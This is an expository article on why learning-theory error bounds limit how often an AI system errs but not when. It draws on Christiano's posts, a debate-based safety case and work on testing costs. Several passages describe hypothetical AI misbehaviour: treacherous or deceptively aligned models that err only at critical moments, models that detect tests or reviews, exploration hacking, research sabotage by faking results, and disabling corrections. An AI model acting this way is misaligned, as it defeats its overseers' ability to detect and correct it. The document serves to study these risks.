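# Learning guarantees that account for when errors occur, not only how often

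## What learning guarantees promise and who can choose the moment of an error

A learning guarantee is a mathematical limit on how badly a machine learning system can perform, given assumptions about its data and how it learns. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies when and how fast programs can learn from examples, has produced many such guarantees. Most limit how often a system errs, but few constrain when the errors occur. Timing hardly matters for a spam filter, where one misfiled email does about as much harm as another, but in a system that controls a power grid, one error at the wrong hour could do more harm than all its other errors combined.

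The theory starts with a *learner*, a procedure that takes in examples and produces a rule for answering new cases. For example, the rule might map each X-ray to a diagnosis. The learner chooses its rule from a set of candidates called the *hypothesis class*, and a setting is *realizable* when the correct rule is in that set. A *loss* function assigns a number to each answer. The simplest version assigns 1 to an error and 0 to a correct answer. The learner's examples come from the *training distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible case.

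The simplest loss treats all errors alike, so we need more terms to discuss timing. The *stake* of a decision is the loss that an error on it would cause. A *critical decision* is one whose stake is comparable to, or larger than, the stakes of all the other decisions combined. Suppose a system makes one million decisions and errs on 1,000 of them, an error rate of 0.1%. One critical decision has a stake of 1,000,000, and every other decision has a stake of 1. If all the errors fall on ordinary decisions, the total loss is 1,000. If one of them falls on the critical decision, the total loss is 1,000,999, even though the error rate is the same.

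If errors fall at random on one decision in a thousand, any given high-stakes decision has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. An *adversarially timed error* occurs when the stakes are highest because something selects that moment, so a low overall error rate doesn't make an error at that moment unlikely.

### Two forms of guarantee, and where time drops out

An *average error bound* limits the share of cases, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the learner errs. Written out for the realizable setting:

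> For every distribution D over cases, with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent training cases from D, the learner produces a rule h such that Pr[h(x) ≠ y] ≤ ε, where (x, y) is a new case from D.

Where no candidate is perfect, the right-hand side becomes ε plus the error rate of the best candidate.

The proof is short for a finite hypothesis class H and a learner that picks any rule matching all its examples. A rule that errs on more than a share ε of cases matches all n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that H contains any such rule that matches every example is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εn), which falls to δ once n reaches (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε. For a million rules, ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%, about 18,500 examples are enough.

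That is a strong guarantee for little data, but it doesn't account for when errors occur. The probability in Pr[h(x) ≠ y] is over the draw of a new case from D. By then h is fixed, and the bound limits only how often D produces a case that h gets wrong. Someone who can choose the case, instead of waiting for D to supply it, can pick one of those and make an error certain.

The other standard form does without a distribution and follows the learner through a sequence. At each step t the learner answers case xₜ with its current rule hₜ, sees the right answer yₜ, and may revise the rule:

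> For every sequence of T cases, Σₜ loss(hₜ(xₜ), yₜ) ≤ R(T) + the smallest Σₜ loss(h(xₜ), yₜ) achieved by any single rule h in H.

*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of a reference policy, here the best single rule in H, and R(T) is an upper bound on it. Regret is *sublinear* if the regret per decision goes to zero as the sequence grows. In a realizable setting, the best rule has no loss. If R(T) also never exceeds some number M, the guarantee becomes a *mistake bound*, meaning the learner makes at most M errors on any sequence that fits some rule in H, regardless of its length or order.

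Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, prefers the sequence form. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, a post on Arbital, he calls the average form "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario", because the data a system sees after training normally come from a different distribution. The sequence form is almost as easy to attain, at least for prediction. Once the next data point arrives, a predictor can score every candidate rule in the class, including those it did not use, so its regret grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. An agent that learns an action's reward only by taking it must try the options one by one, and its regret typically grows in proportion to the size of the class.

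A guarantee that holds for every sequence still doesn't control when errors occur. It bounds a sum over the steps t, and that sum is the same whichever steps have the large errors. Someone responsible for a critical decision would want a guarantee that the stake times the error is small at every step of every sequence. A mistake bound M guarantees only that the total loss is at most the sum of the M largest stakes. In the example with a million decisions, a limit of 1,000 errors allows a loss of 1,000,999 and a limit of 10 errors allows 1,000,009, so a hundredfold drop in errors reduces the worst-case loss by less than 0.1%.

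Another weakness of regret is that good results in one place can offset bad ones in another. Christiano imagines a predictor guaranteed only to do as well in total as any human could. Suppose it can also predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each correct prediction of that detail puts it a point ahead of the human standard, and it can lose that point by making a completely wrong prediction when someone uses it for an important decision. If the trivial details outnumber the important predictions, it can get every important prediction wrong and still meet its guarantee.

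He proposes comparing the predictor with a richer reference class that includes people who consult the predictor but fall back on their own judgment when it matters. Such a team would easily beat the point-spender. He calls this repair "unsatisfying", and it doesn't solve the problem, because regret against the richer class is still summed over all decisions, and any allowance above zero leaves room for an error on the critical one.

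*Learning Theory*, a current research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that continually training a system on the cases it meets gives an average-case regret bound, which still allows individual errors. It raises the same worry about oversight methods that establish a property such as honesty in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, and the question of whether anything could restrict what a system can do in the rest.

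### Christiano's case for designing around the worst moment

Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* (last edited 11 February 2016 on the AI Alignment Forum) considers what this means for someone building a system. It argues that no training set contains every feature of a domain, so there is never a point when training is over and only safe operation remains. A mistake bound can still hold, because ignorance of a feature that never comes up does no damage. But the learner makes its errors when a missing feature does come up, and it has no control over when that happens. A proof that the system works would need an extra assumption about when errors occur. Christiano had no good candidate for one and thought there were fundamental obstacles to finding any.

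He considered three responses. The first is to abandon supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), which he thought would be a massive handicap given how well it works. The second is to understand supervised learning deeply enough to control the errors that learners make along the way. He thought nobody was close to doing this, and he was unsure whether the statements one would want to prove are even true. The third is to build systems that can tolerate a small number of errors at the worst possible times, which he judged the least demanding and most useful option.

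He showed how severe the standard is by applying it to a proposal of his own. In one example, the training process asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. It checks the answer by asking the same question about 1 to 4,000 and about 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if the three are consistent. It then picks one of the halves at random and checks that answer the same way, continuing until it reaches a claim about a single number, which a person verifies by hand. An AI that never fails any of these checks gets every answer right, by induction. But if the AI has one false belief, that 1 is prime, it gets the parity of the whole range wrong even though its answers are consistent at every split. The checks expose the error only if the random choices lead to the number 1, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance. The AI therefore gives about 8,000 wrong answers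 on average before it is corrected, although from outside it seems to have made only one mistake.

Christiano grants that some algorithms may fail this test and still work in practice. He treats failure mainly as a symptom of an underlying flaw. In the primes example, the flaw is that everything that matters happens in a tiny part of the tree, which the training data almost never reach. A system that provably works under adversarial errors has neither that flaw nor similar ones that nobody has thought of. This standard seems too strict for a low-stakes product, but it is hard to see how a weaker one would suffice where a single error could be ruinous.

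A bound on errors also holds only while the learner gets feedback and keeps learning from it. If developers train a system for a month and then release a frozen copy, nothing limits how often the copy repeats the same error. When feedback is sparse, the count understates the errors. If a person reviews a random 1% of decisions, each counted error represents about a hundred bad decisions.

His next post, *Handling errors with arguments*, tries to meet the standard by having several AIs compete, and its argument again depends on each AI satisfying an online guarantee.

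### Who or what selects the moment

So far the adversary has been a device for proofs. Christiano also describes two ways errors could actually be adversarial, but warns that both are outlandish.

In the one he calls "simulations", the learner is Bayesian, meaning that it assigns a probability to each of many hypotheses and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. Some hypotheses differ greatly from the truth but make the same predictions in almost every case, so evidence hardly counts against them. One such hypothesis is that the world is a computer simulation about to stop. A learner that gives this hypothesis some weight behaves normally for years, then strangely at the moment it expects the simulation to stop.

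In the other, "evolution", aliens breed humans to solve puzzles by allowing them one child for each puzzle solved. The humans come to care about many things besides puzzles. If they learn that a particular puzzle affects the outside world, some may answer it badly on purpose, perhaps to escape. Machine learning also searches through many models and keeps those that do well in training. A model can do well because it has the properties its developers want, or because it has something like a survival instinct and performing well is how it survives.

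The two stories and the ordinary worst case of learning theory put the choice of moment in three different places.

The environment can choose when an error occurs by picking the order of cases. For example, a fraudster can probe a bank's detection system until a forged payment slips through and then repeat the trick with the largest sum available, and the detector has no control over when this happens.

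A hypothesis inside the learner can determine when an error occurs, as in the simulation story. A *treacherous hypothesis* predicts correctly until a moment when a wrong prediction does the most harm. The learner around it still works as designed, and its designer can write down exactly how hypotheses gain and lose weight.

Alternatively, the whole trained model can behave differently when stakes are high. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, describes the general failure, in which a model performs well on the training distribution but has some input on which it behaves unacceptably in deployment. Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley connects this with deceptive alignment, in which a system acts as intended only while people supervise it. Plaut points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026) that the move from supervised to unsupervised operation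 is itself a change of distribution, and this change triggers the deceptive behavior.

A theorem that covers a hostile environment need not cover a hostile model. The theorem has the form "for every sequence of cases, algorithm A makes at most M errors". It allows any sequence, but A is fixed, and the proof relies on what A does, for instance that it discards each rule that has just given a wrong answer. Training a large neural network produces a function that scored well, and nobody has shown that its internal workings carry out A. If those workings select the moment of the error, the adversary is inside the learner, which the proof assumed would carry out A. The bound also assumes that a correction follows every error, but a model that errs at the critical moment might do so by disabling whatever delivers the corrections.

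Christiano answers part of this. A design that tolerates a few errors at the worst times doesn't depend on what caused them. Suppose selection continues while the system is in use, and the search could have found a model that simply does its job. Selection then favors that model over a rival each time the rival "decides to pull a punch", which limits the number of such episodes. Christiano acknowledges that the search may be unable to find any model that performs reliably. He sets this case aside as a failure of the learning algorithm to meet its own guarantee, though he allows that designing good learning algorithms may be the hardest part of the problem. His argument therefore covers the third source of timing only by assuming that the trained system satisfies the guarantee, which is the point in doubt.

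Plaut acknowledges a similar limit in his own work, which trains agents to ask for help when they are uncertain. He expects that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the method to be part of the training that makes an agent aligned, not a way to detect agents that are already misaligned.

Timing of this last kind requires a model to tell when an error would matter, and current systems show one part of that ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being evaluated, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which quotes the card. Recognizing a test does not show that a model intends to time its errors, but it does make it possible for the model to behave differently in tests and in real use. It also makes test results weaker evidence, because an error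 rate measured on cases that a model recognizes as tests may not carry over to cases that it takes to be real.

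## Deciding whether a low average error rate is enough

An average error bound is easy to obtain and is enough for many systems. Whether it is enough for a given system depends on whether errors tend to fall on the high-stakes decisions. Suppose that each of the million decisions from the previous section has the same 0.1% chance of an error. The 999,999 ordinary decisions add about 1,000 to the expected loss, and the critical decision adds 0.1% of 1,000,000, or another 1,000, for a total of about 2,000. In that section's bad case, there are as many errors but one falls on the critical decision, and the loss is about 500 times as large.

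Even the mean loss of 2,000 is a little misleading, because no single run produces it. The loss is about 1,000 in 999 runs out of 1,000, and about 1,001,000 in the remaining run. An operator who will run the system only once, and could not survive the larger loss, cares more about that one-in-a-thousand chance than about the mean. The next section covers measures designed for this situation, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%.

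A standard identity separates what an average error bound controls from what it leaves open. For N decisions:

> expected loss = N × (average stake × average error rate + covariance of stake and error)

The covariance is positive when errors concentrate on high-stakes decisions. An average error bound limits only the first term, which is 2,000 in the example. The covariance term can add another 999,000 if one of the 1,000 errors falls on the critical decision. The correlation between stake and error is then only about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most analysts would dismiss it as noise.

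### Carrying an average to a different distribution

Someone who picks the moment of an error is in effect drawing cases from a different distribution. Let D be the distribution in training or testing and D′ the one that the system actually meets. Let B be the largest value of D′(x)/D(x) over all cases x, known as the largest density ratio. If the sums run over the cases that the rule gets wrong, then

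> Pr[error under D′] = Σ D′(x) = Σ (D′(x)/D(x)) · D(x) ≤ B · Pr[error under D].

So the new error rate is at most B times the old one. This bound is useful when the shift is modest. If a diagnostic system errs on 0.1% of patients at one hospital, and no kind of patient is more than three times as common at a second hospital, it errs on at most 0.3% of patients at the second, assuming the right diagnosis for each case stays the same. If D′ can produce a case that D never does, B is infinite and the inequality doesn't limit the new error rate.

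The bound is also uninformative in the running example. The critical case makes up one millionth of D, and an adversary who chooses the moment puts all the weight of D′ on that case, so B is 1,000,000. The bound on the error probability is then 1,000,000 × 0.1% = 1,000, but a probability can never exceed 1.

*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) proves a family of bounds that includes this one as a limiting case. The others replace the largest ratio with a kind of average ratio, which helps when only a few unimportant cases have large ratios. It doesn't help here, because D′ puts all its weight on one case, which makes the average and the largest ratio equal.

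They also show that little room for improvement remains. Multiplying the probability of every case the rule gets wrong by r, and shrinking the other probabilities to compensate, makes the error rate exactly r times as high. If the error rate starts at 0.1%, an r of 1,000 produces a distribution on which the system is always wrong. The average therefore gives no reason to expect success at the critical decision, though this doesn't show that the system will fail there.

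### The testing bill

One response is to lower the average error rate until the inequality gives a useful bound. Suppose we want at most a 1% chance of error on the critical case. All of the system's errors might fall on that case, so the average error rate must be at most 1% of one millionth, or 10⁻⁸. The training bound from the previous section, which needed about 18,500 examples for an error rate of 0.1%, needs about 1.8 billion for a rate of 10⁻⁸.

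Confirming a very low error rate by testing also takes many trials. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more at 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, which requires about 3/p trials, all without errors. For p = 10⁻⁸, that is about 300 million. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the same calculation for safety tests of AI models and gets 299 error-free trials for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 299,572 for 0.001%. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as a working limit on what is feasible, and the largest of the eight test suites in that analysis has 2,100 prompts.

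The car industry faced this problem earlier. To demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on Engineering.com. The article draws on *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock conclude that existing test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough.

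The figure of 300 million trials is also optimistic. The test allows no errors, so a system whose true error rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ would fail 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would have to be almost 60 times better than the standard. The trials must also be independent, but testers often write many variations on one template. Kaur gives the usual correction for this. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, a tester needs 3.4 times as many trials, or about a billion. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% has a smaller effect, increasing the number of independent trials needed from 300 million to 460 million.

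Of the 300 million random tests, only about 300 would contain the critical case, and the rest provide no evidence about it. A tester who could draw critical cases directly would need just 299 clean trials. If the tests contain no critical cases, even 300 million clean results provide no evidence about how the model handles them. Kaur generalizes this point. Suppose a model causes harm only on inputs that the tests almost never reach but that make up nearly all of deployment. The test results are then clean, yet the deployed system nearly always fails. A clean test therefore puts no limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking the test and deployment distributions.

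Kaur also checked how far apart the distributions are in practice by comparing two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within a set were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But that comparison covers ordinary use, and attackers' prompts may be closer to the test sets. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of attackers' prompts.

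Testers also rarely fix the number of trials in advance. They stop when the results look good enough, which invalidates the simple calculation. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a stopping rule that remains valid when testers stop this way. It limits the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure testers haven't yet seen.

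The rule works like a betting game. On every test, a gambler bets that this probability is below some threshold u. A test with no new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, and a new kind of failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u). As long as the probability is u or higher, the odds don't favor the gambler, so there is at most a 5% chance that the capital reaches 20 times its starting value before the probability falls below u. Testing can stop when the capital reaches that level. (The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points.) On a dataset of about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, with 538 categories of failure, the rule needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%.

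That improves on stopping when the results look good, but the bound covers only how often new failures appear, and a category that no tester has seen could do any amount of harm. The method can also handle tests that differ from deployment, provided the tester knows the density ratio and it never exceeds some B. λ can then be at most 1/B. In the running example, with B at 1,000,000 and u at 1%, each clean test multiplies the capital by at most 1 + 10⁻⁸. Reaching 20 then takes about 300 million tests, the same number as before.

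Testers can use fewer prompts if they deliberately try to make the system misbehave, which is called red-teaming. Kaur calculates that a single red-teaming campaign can provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a failure with a 0.1% rate, if the campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative. Measuring the first requires a reference model known to have the flaw, and the measurement overstates the campaign's power if the model under test behaves better whenever it detects a test. A later section covers methods that estimate the rate of rare failures without sampling any.

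### When errors ignore stakes, or critical cases are common

A low average error rate is enough if errors are independent of the stakes and the operator can accept the remaining risk that errors will fall on high-stakes decisions by chance. Independence makes the covariance term zero, so the expected loss is the error rate times the total stakes. Cosmic rays that flip bits in a computer's memory cause errors that are nearly independent of the stakes, since the rays strike regardless of what the computer is deciding.

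A learned system's errors probably aren't independent of the stakes. High-stakes moments, such as when a power grid is close to collapse, tend to be unusual, so a learner has usually seen few examples of them. It may therefore make more errors when the stakes are high, even if nobody arranges it. An operator can check for this by comparing error rates at different levels of stakes, which works well if each level contains hundreds of decisions. But if only one decision in a million is critical, the first evidence that errors depend on the stakes could be a disaster.

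A low average error rate can also be enough if critical cases are common. When they make up a share c of the distribution, the error rate on them is at most the average error rate divided by c.

| Critical cases as a share of all cases | Highest error rate on them if the average is 0.1% | Clean random tests needed to show at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300,000 |
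| 0.0001% | 100% | 300 million |

An emergency department where one patient in ten is in danger belongs in the first row of the table, and its managers can learn most of what they need to know from an ordinary test program. The running example belongs in the last row. A tester can move a system up the table by adding critical cases to the tests, but has to know in advance what those cases look like, and the artificial cases have to resemble real ones in the ways that affect the system's behavior. Comparing inputs received after deployment with those in the tests gives some warning that the added cases were inadequate, at least if unfamiliar inputs arrive before the critical one.

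Both conditions concern averages within a group of critical cases, so they don't protect against an adversary who can pick a particular case from the group. If the error rate among endangered patients is 1%, an attacker can still look for the patients in that 1%.

### Low stakes and quick retraining

The remaining case where a low average error rate is enough is a low-stakes situation. Informally, this is one where any small number of decisions hardly matters, so people care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Among other things, this means that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control away from people. Christiano proposed the low-stakes case in 2021 as a part of the alignment problem that researchers could work on separately, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues,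 2025) builds on his definition.

Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected final value of everything if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned system, meaning one that does what its developers intend, makes all later decisions. Let ρ be the most that the choice of output can change Uₜ at any step. Let k be the retraining delay, so that the system can learn from the data up to step t before it makes decision t + k. The goal is for the system's total value to fall short of the aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T.

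The definition of Uₜ looks odd at first, but it allows a neat argument. Write yₜ for the system's actual output and yₜ* for the output that an aligned system would have given. Once the system has acted at step t, the expected value is Uₜ(yₜ). That figure already assumes an aligned decision at step t + 1, so it equals Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*). Adding up the value lost at each step therefore gives a sum in which everything cancels except the two ends:

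> Σₜ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)] = U₁(y₁*) − U_T(y_T)

If the expected value starts at 100 and the first three decisions take it to 97, 97 and 90, the losses are 3, 0 and 7, and the total shortfall is 10. The right-hand side is the difference between what an aligned system would have achieved and what this one achieved. The left-hand side is a sum of losses on single decisions, which is the kind of quantity that online learning can bound. The sum includes long-term and irreversible effects, because an output that ruins the future has a very large loss at the step where it occurs.

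The √T comes from gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) quotes the classic result that total regret is at most 1.5 × W × G × √T, where W is the width of the set of allowed parameters and G is the steepest slope of any loss. This bound holds even if an adversary picks each loss after seeing the learner's current parameters.

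This follows from comparing the learner with the best fixed parameters. Each update moves the learner toward them by an amount that depends on its excess loss, apart from some overshoot. Summing over all the updates bounds the total excess loss, or regret, by two terms, W²/(2η) for a final step size η and G²/2 times the sum of all the step sizes. If step t has size W/(G√t), the first term is half of WG√T and the second is at most WG√T. The slope G grows in proportion to ρ, so the bound grows as ρ√T. For a delay of k, k learners can take turns, so that each has its feedback before it acts again. Their regrets add up to about ρ√(kT), which is within the bound Christiano asks for.

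All this assumes that the losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Neural networks have losses that are not convex. Christiano argues that a failure to find the best parameters should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He adds that anyone with a workable alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. That seems reasonable as a heuristic, but it isn't a proof, and it would need to hold for the argument to apply to a real system. The argument also assumes a perfect measure of Uₜ, whereas the value of a decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years.

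Suppose a million decisions each have a stake of 1, so that ρ is 1, and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Leaving out the constant factor, the bound is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or a tenth of the total stakes. Cutting the delay to 10 decisions reduces that to 1%. If the critical decision is included again, ρ is 1,000,000 and the bound with a delay of 100 is 100 billion, although the stakes total only about 2 million. Even immediate retraining gives a bound of one billion. Running the system for longer doesn't help, because ρk√T is never smaller than ρ, so the bound never rules out the full loss on the critical decision.

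An operator who relies on low stakes is therefore relying on the assumed values of ρ and k, and should monitor both. Feedback that arrives late shows that k was too small. A loss larger than anyone thought possible shows that ρ was too small, but only after the damage is done. Even when stakes are low, a system whose behavior people can't understand can cause harm through thousands of small decisions that each look fine to them, and quick retraining on a bad objective wouldn't fix that.

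### When people review only a sample

Retraining also depends on someone noticing the errors, and people can usually check only some of the decisions. If they check a random 1%, each mistake they count represents about 100 bad decisions, so by Christiano's reckoning a guarantee of at most ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions. In a run of a million decisions, that is an error rate of 0.1%, which is no better than the system in the running example despite the low mistake bound.

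The average also hides long delays, since a single mistake has a 5% chance of going uncaught for about 300 decisions, by the same arithmetic that gave 299 tests above. For a √T regret bound, the learner can give each reviewed decision 100 times the weight to make up for the unreviewed ones. This keeps its estimates right on average but makes them noisier, and the bound grows tenfold rather than a hundredfold as a mistake bound does. Even so, in the case above with a delay of 100, the regret bound rises from a tenth of everything at stake to all of it, so it is no longer useful.

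These figures depend on the learner being unable to tell which decisions reviewers will check. A model that could tell might behave well on those and badly on the rest, and no amount of random review would correct it. Random review is also a poor safeguard for a critical decision, because there is only a 1% chance that anyone checks it, and checking it afterward changes nothing. Christiano sees these problems as the main reason to review a substantial share of decisions. He also suggests steering the learner's attention toward the cases most likely to surprise it.

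### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues sketch what a complete argument of this type might look like. Their sketch is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does AI research in an offline datacenter. It works for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks and sends back something like a research paper, and then the operators reset the datacenter. Buhl and colleagues mainly consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

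Since people may not be able to judge such work directly, the developers train the agent through debate, in which two AIs argue about an answer and a person judges the outcome. To keep this practical, the debaters break a claim into smaller ones and follow only one branch down to something a person can check. Older versions of debate are vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a huge number is prime, and supports this by splitting the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. Quick tests can show both sides that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of the claims is false. But to find out which one, they would have to find a factor, which may be practically impossible.

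The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with this. A *prover* answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims, and an *estimator* assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and commits to whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the right direction. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false, and the prover has little to gain from challenging any of them.

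Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when training reaches an approximate equilibrium (a point where neither side can gain much by changing strategy, given that the prover commits first), the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The theorem mainly requires that some prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the arguments are *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has probability x of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most s times x, for some fixed number s. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug has an s of 4 when two-thirds of them do.

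Each condition may fail on at most a share ε/s^(d+1) of questions, where d is the depth of the debate. With s = 4, a depth of 5 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees correct answers on more than 95% of questions, but only if each condition fails on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million. If the conditions fail more often, the protocol tends to reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones. Developers would have some warning, because the prover's average reward would fall below a known threshold.

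An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error. Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch before the protocol was published, and they expect that a better protocol could replace it. The theorem still covers only the average question, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular question.

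The safety case relies on the rest of its argument to show that a low average error rate is enough. The first claim is that training reached an equilibrium. A model could prevent this by *exploration hacking*, avoiding certain strategies so that training never rewards them, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The next claim is that a system in equilibrium makes errors in at most a small share of cases. To keep that share below ε after deployment, the developers continue to run a debate on every action and retrain the agent every k steps. The last claim is that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

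For that last claim they assume the worst about each error and count how many it would take to cause a disaster, a number they call Z. Suppose a run involves 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and effective sabotage requires 100 bad actions. The agent takes an average of ten bad actions per run, well below 100, but one run in ten could still contain 100 bad actions while the others contain none. Retraining therefore has to catch a cluster of bad actions while it is still forming, and the resets have to stop agents from building on one another's errors. Z may also shrink, because an agent that becomes more capable through continued training might need fewer actions to do the same damage.

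If a single bad action is enough, Z is 1 and the last claim fails by definition. The claim about deployment also fails, because retraining after the first error comes too late. The paper's regret bound has the same limit. It adds a term ρε′T to Christiano's ρk√T for the errors that training never removes, where ε′ is the error rate in equilibrium. With an ε′ of 0.1% and the running example's ρ of 1,000,000, that term alone is one billion. The paper acknowledges that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but suggests the approach could still be valuable if it let people safely use early systems for research on aligning later ones.

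For higher stakes, they hope to apply something like online training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. The system could then propose many actions and discard the bad ones, although this works less well if the model makes the same error in all of them. They also find it plausible that people make fewer mistakes in judging debates when the consequences are worse, which would leave mostly harmless errors. This assumes a negative covariance between stakes and errors, but an agent that looks for the judges' blind spots would push the covariance in the positive direction.

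UK AISI lists several of these gaps as open research questions. It asks how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases, whether developers can hold the error rate at ε once the system is in use, and whether training-like methods can work on candidate actions. It also asks whether theory can connect an adversary's power to the severity of the failure it can cause, from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. The institute knows of no earlier work on this last question, the one that deals directly with stakes.

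## Weighting errors by cost and bounding the worst fraction of cases

A bound on average error does not determine whether the errors fall on the decisions with the highest stakes. A designer can partly address this by including the stakes in the quantity that the learner minimizes. If the stakes are known in advance, the designer can weight each error in proportion to its stakes. If they aren't, the designer can minimize the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, which guards against every assignment of stakes up to a certain size.

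### Deciding by expected cost

When the cost of each error is known, the simplest method is to train the model as usual and change only how its predictions are turned into decisions. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a *cost matrix*, a table of what each answer costs under each possible truth. The best answer is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the model's probability for each truth. If failing to warn of a grid collapse costs 1,000,000 and a false alarm costs 1, the operator should sound the alarm whenever the probability of a collapse is above about one in a million.

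This rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the model estimates the risk as one in ten million when it is really one in a hundred thousand, no alarm sounds, although the expected loss is ten times the cost of an alarm. Checking such small probabilities also takes a lot of data. By the calculation in the previous section, showing that the risk is below one in a million takes about three million moments of the same kind without a collapse.

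Elkan also proves that an ordinary classifier can be made to produce cost-sensitive decisions by changing the proportion of negative examples in its training data. In the grid example, developers would keep every collapse but only one in a million uneventful moments. The classifier would still treat both kinds of error alike, but the ratio of collapses to uneventful moments in its training data would be a million times higher.

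### Resampling cases in proportion to their stakes

Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe extended this idea in 2003 to stakes that vary from case to case. Their method is a *reduction*, meaning that it converts the cost-sensitive problem into an ordinary one that any standard learner can handle. Let s(x) be the stake of case x, and let s̄ be the average stake under the training distribution D. Define a new distribution D̂ by D̂(x) = D(x) · s(x)/s̄, so that raising a case's stake tenfold makes it ten times as prominent relative to the others. If the sums run over the cases that a rule gets wrong, then

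> expected loss = Σ D(x) · s(x) = s̄ · Σ D̂(x) = s̄ · Pr[error under D̂].

The rule with the lowest ordinary error rate under D̂ therefore has the lowest expected cost under D. If the average error under D̂ is at most ε, the expected loss per decision is at most s̄ε.

The method draws cases from D̂ by keeping each training case with probability s(x)/Z, where Z is the highest possible stake. Duplicating high-stakes cases would also produce the right proportions, but a learner may memorize the copies. Since one pass can discard most of the data, Zadrozny, Langford and Abe make several passes, train a classifier on each sample and combine the results.

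In the running example, Z is 1,000,000. The critical case always survives, and each of the 999,999 ordinary cases has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. About two cases remain, and the learner has to choose among all its candidate rules using only those.

With enough data, though, the weighted guarantee is much stronger than an unweighted one with the same error bound. The critical case makes up half of D̂, so a fixed rule that gets it wrong has a weighted error rate of at least 50%, and any bound below 50% rules that error out. For a class of a million rules and 99% confidence, the formula from the first section requires 37 surviving cases, or about 18 million cases before resampling.

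If some candidate rule is perfect, ordinary training on those 18 million cases would do just as well, because it would bring the unweighted error rate below one in a million. Resampling adds no evidence, but it matters when no candidate is perfect and the learner has to choose which errors to accept.

An adversary can exploit the errors that the guarantee still allows. A bound on expected loss limits each case's stake multiplied by its frequency. If a second case has a stake of 1,000,000 and comes up once in a billion decisions, it makes up only about 0.05% of D̂, so a rule with a weighted error rate of 0.1% may get it wrong. That may be acceptable if the case is that rare, but someone who can cause it at will can raise its frequency to 1.

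### Why large weights need so much data

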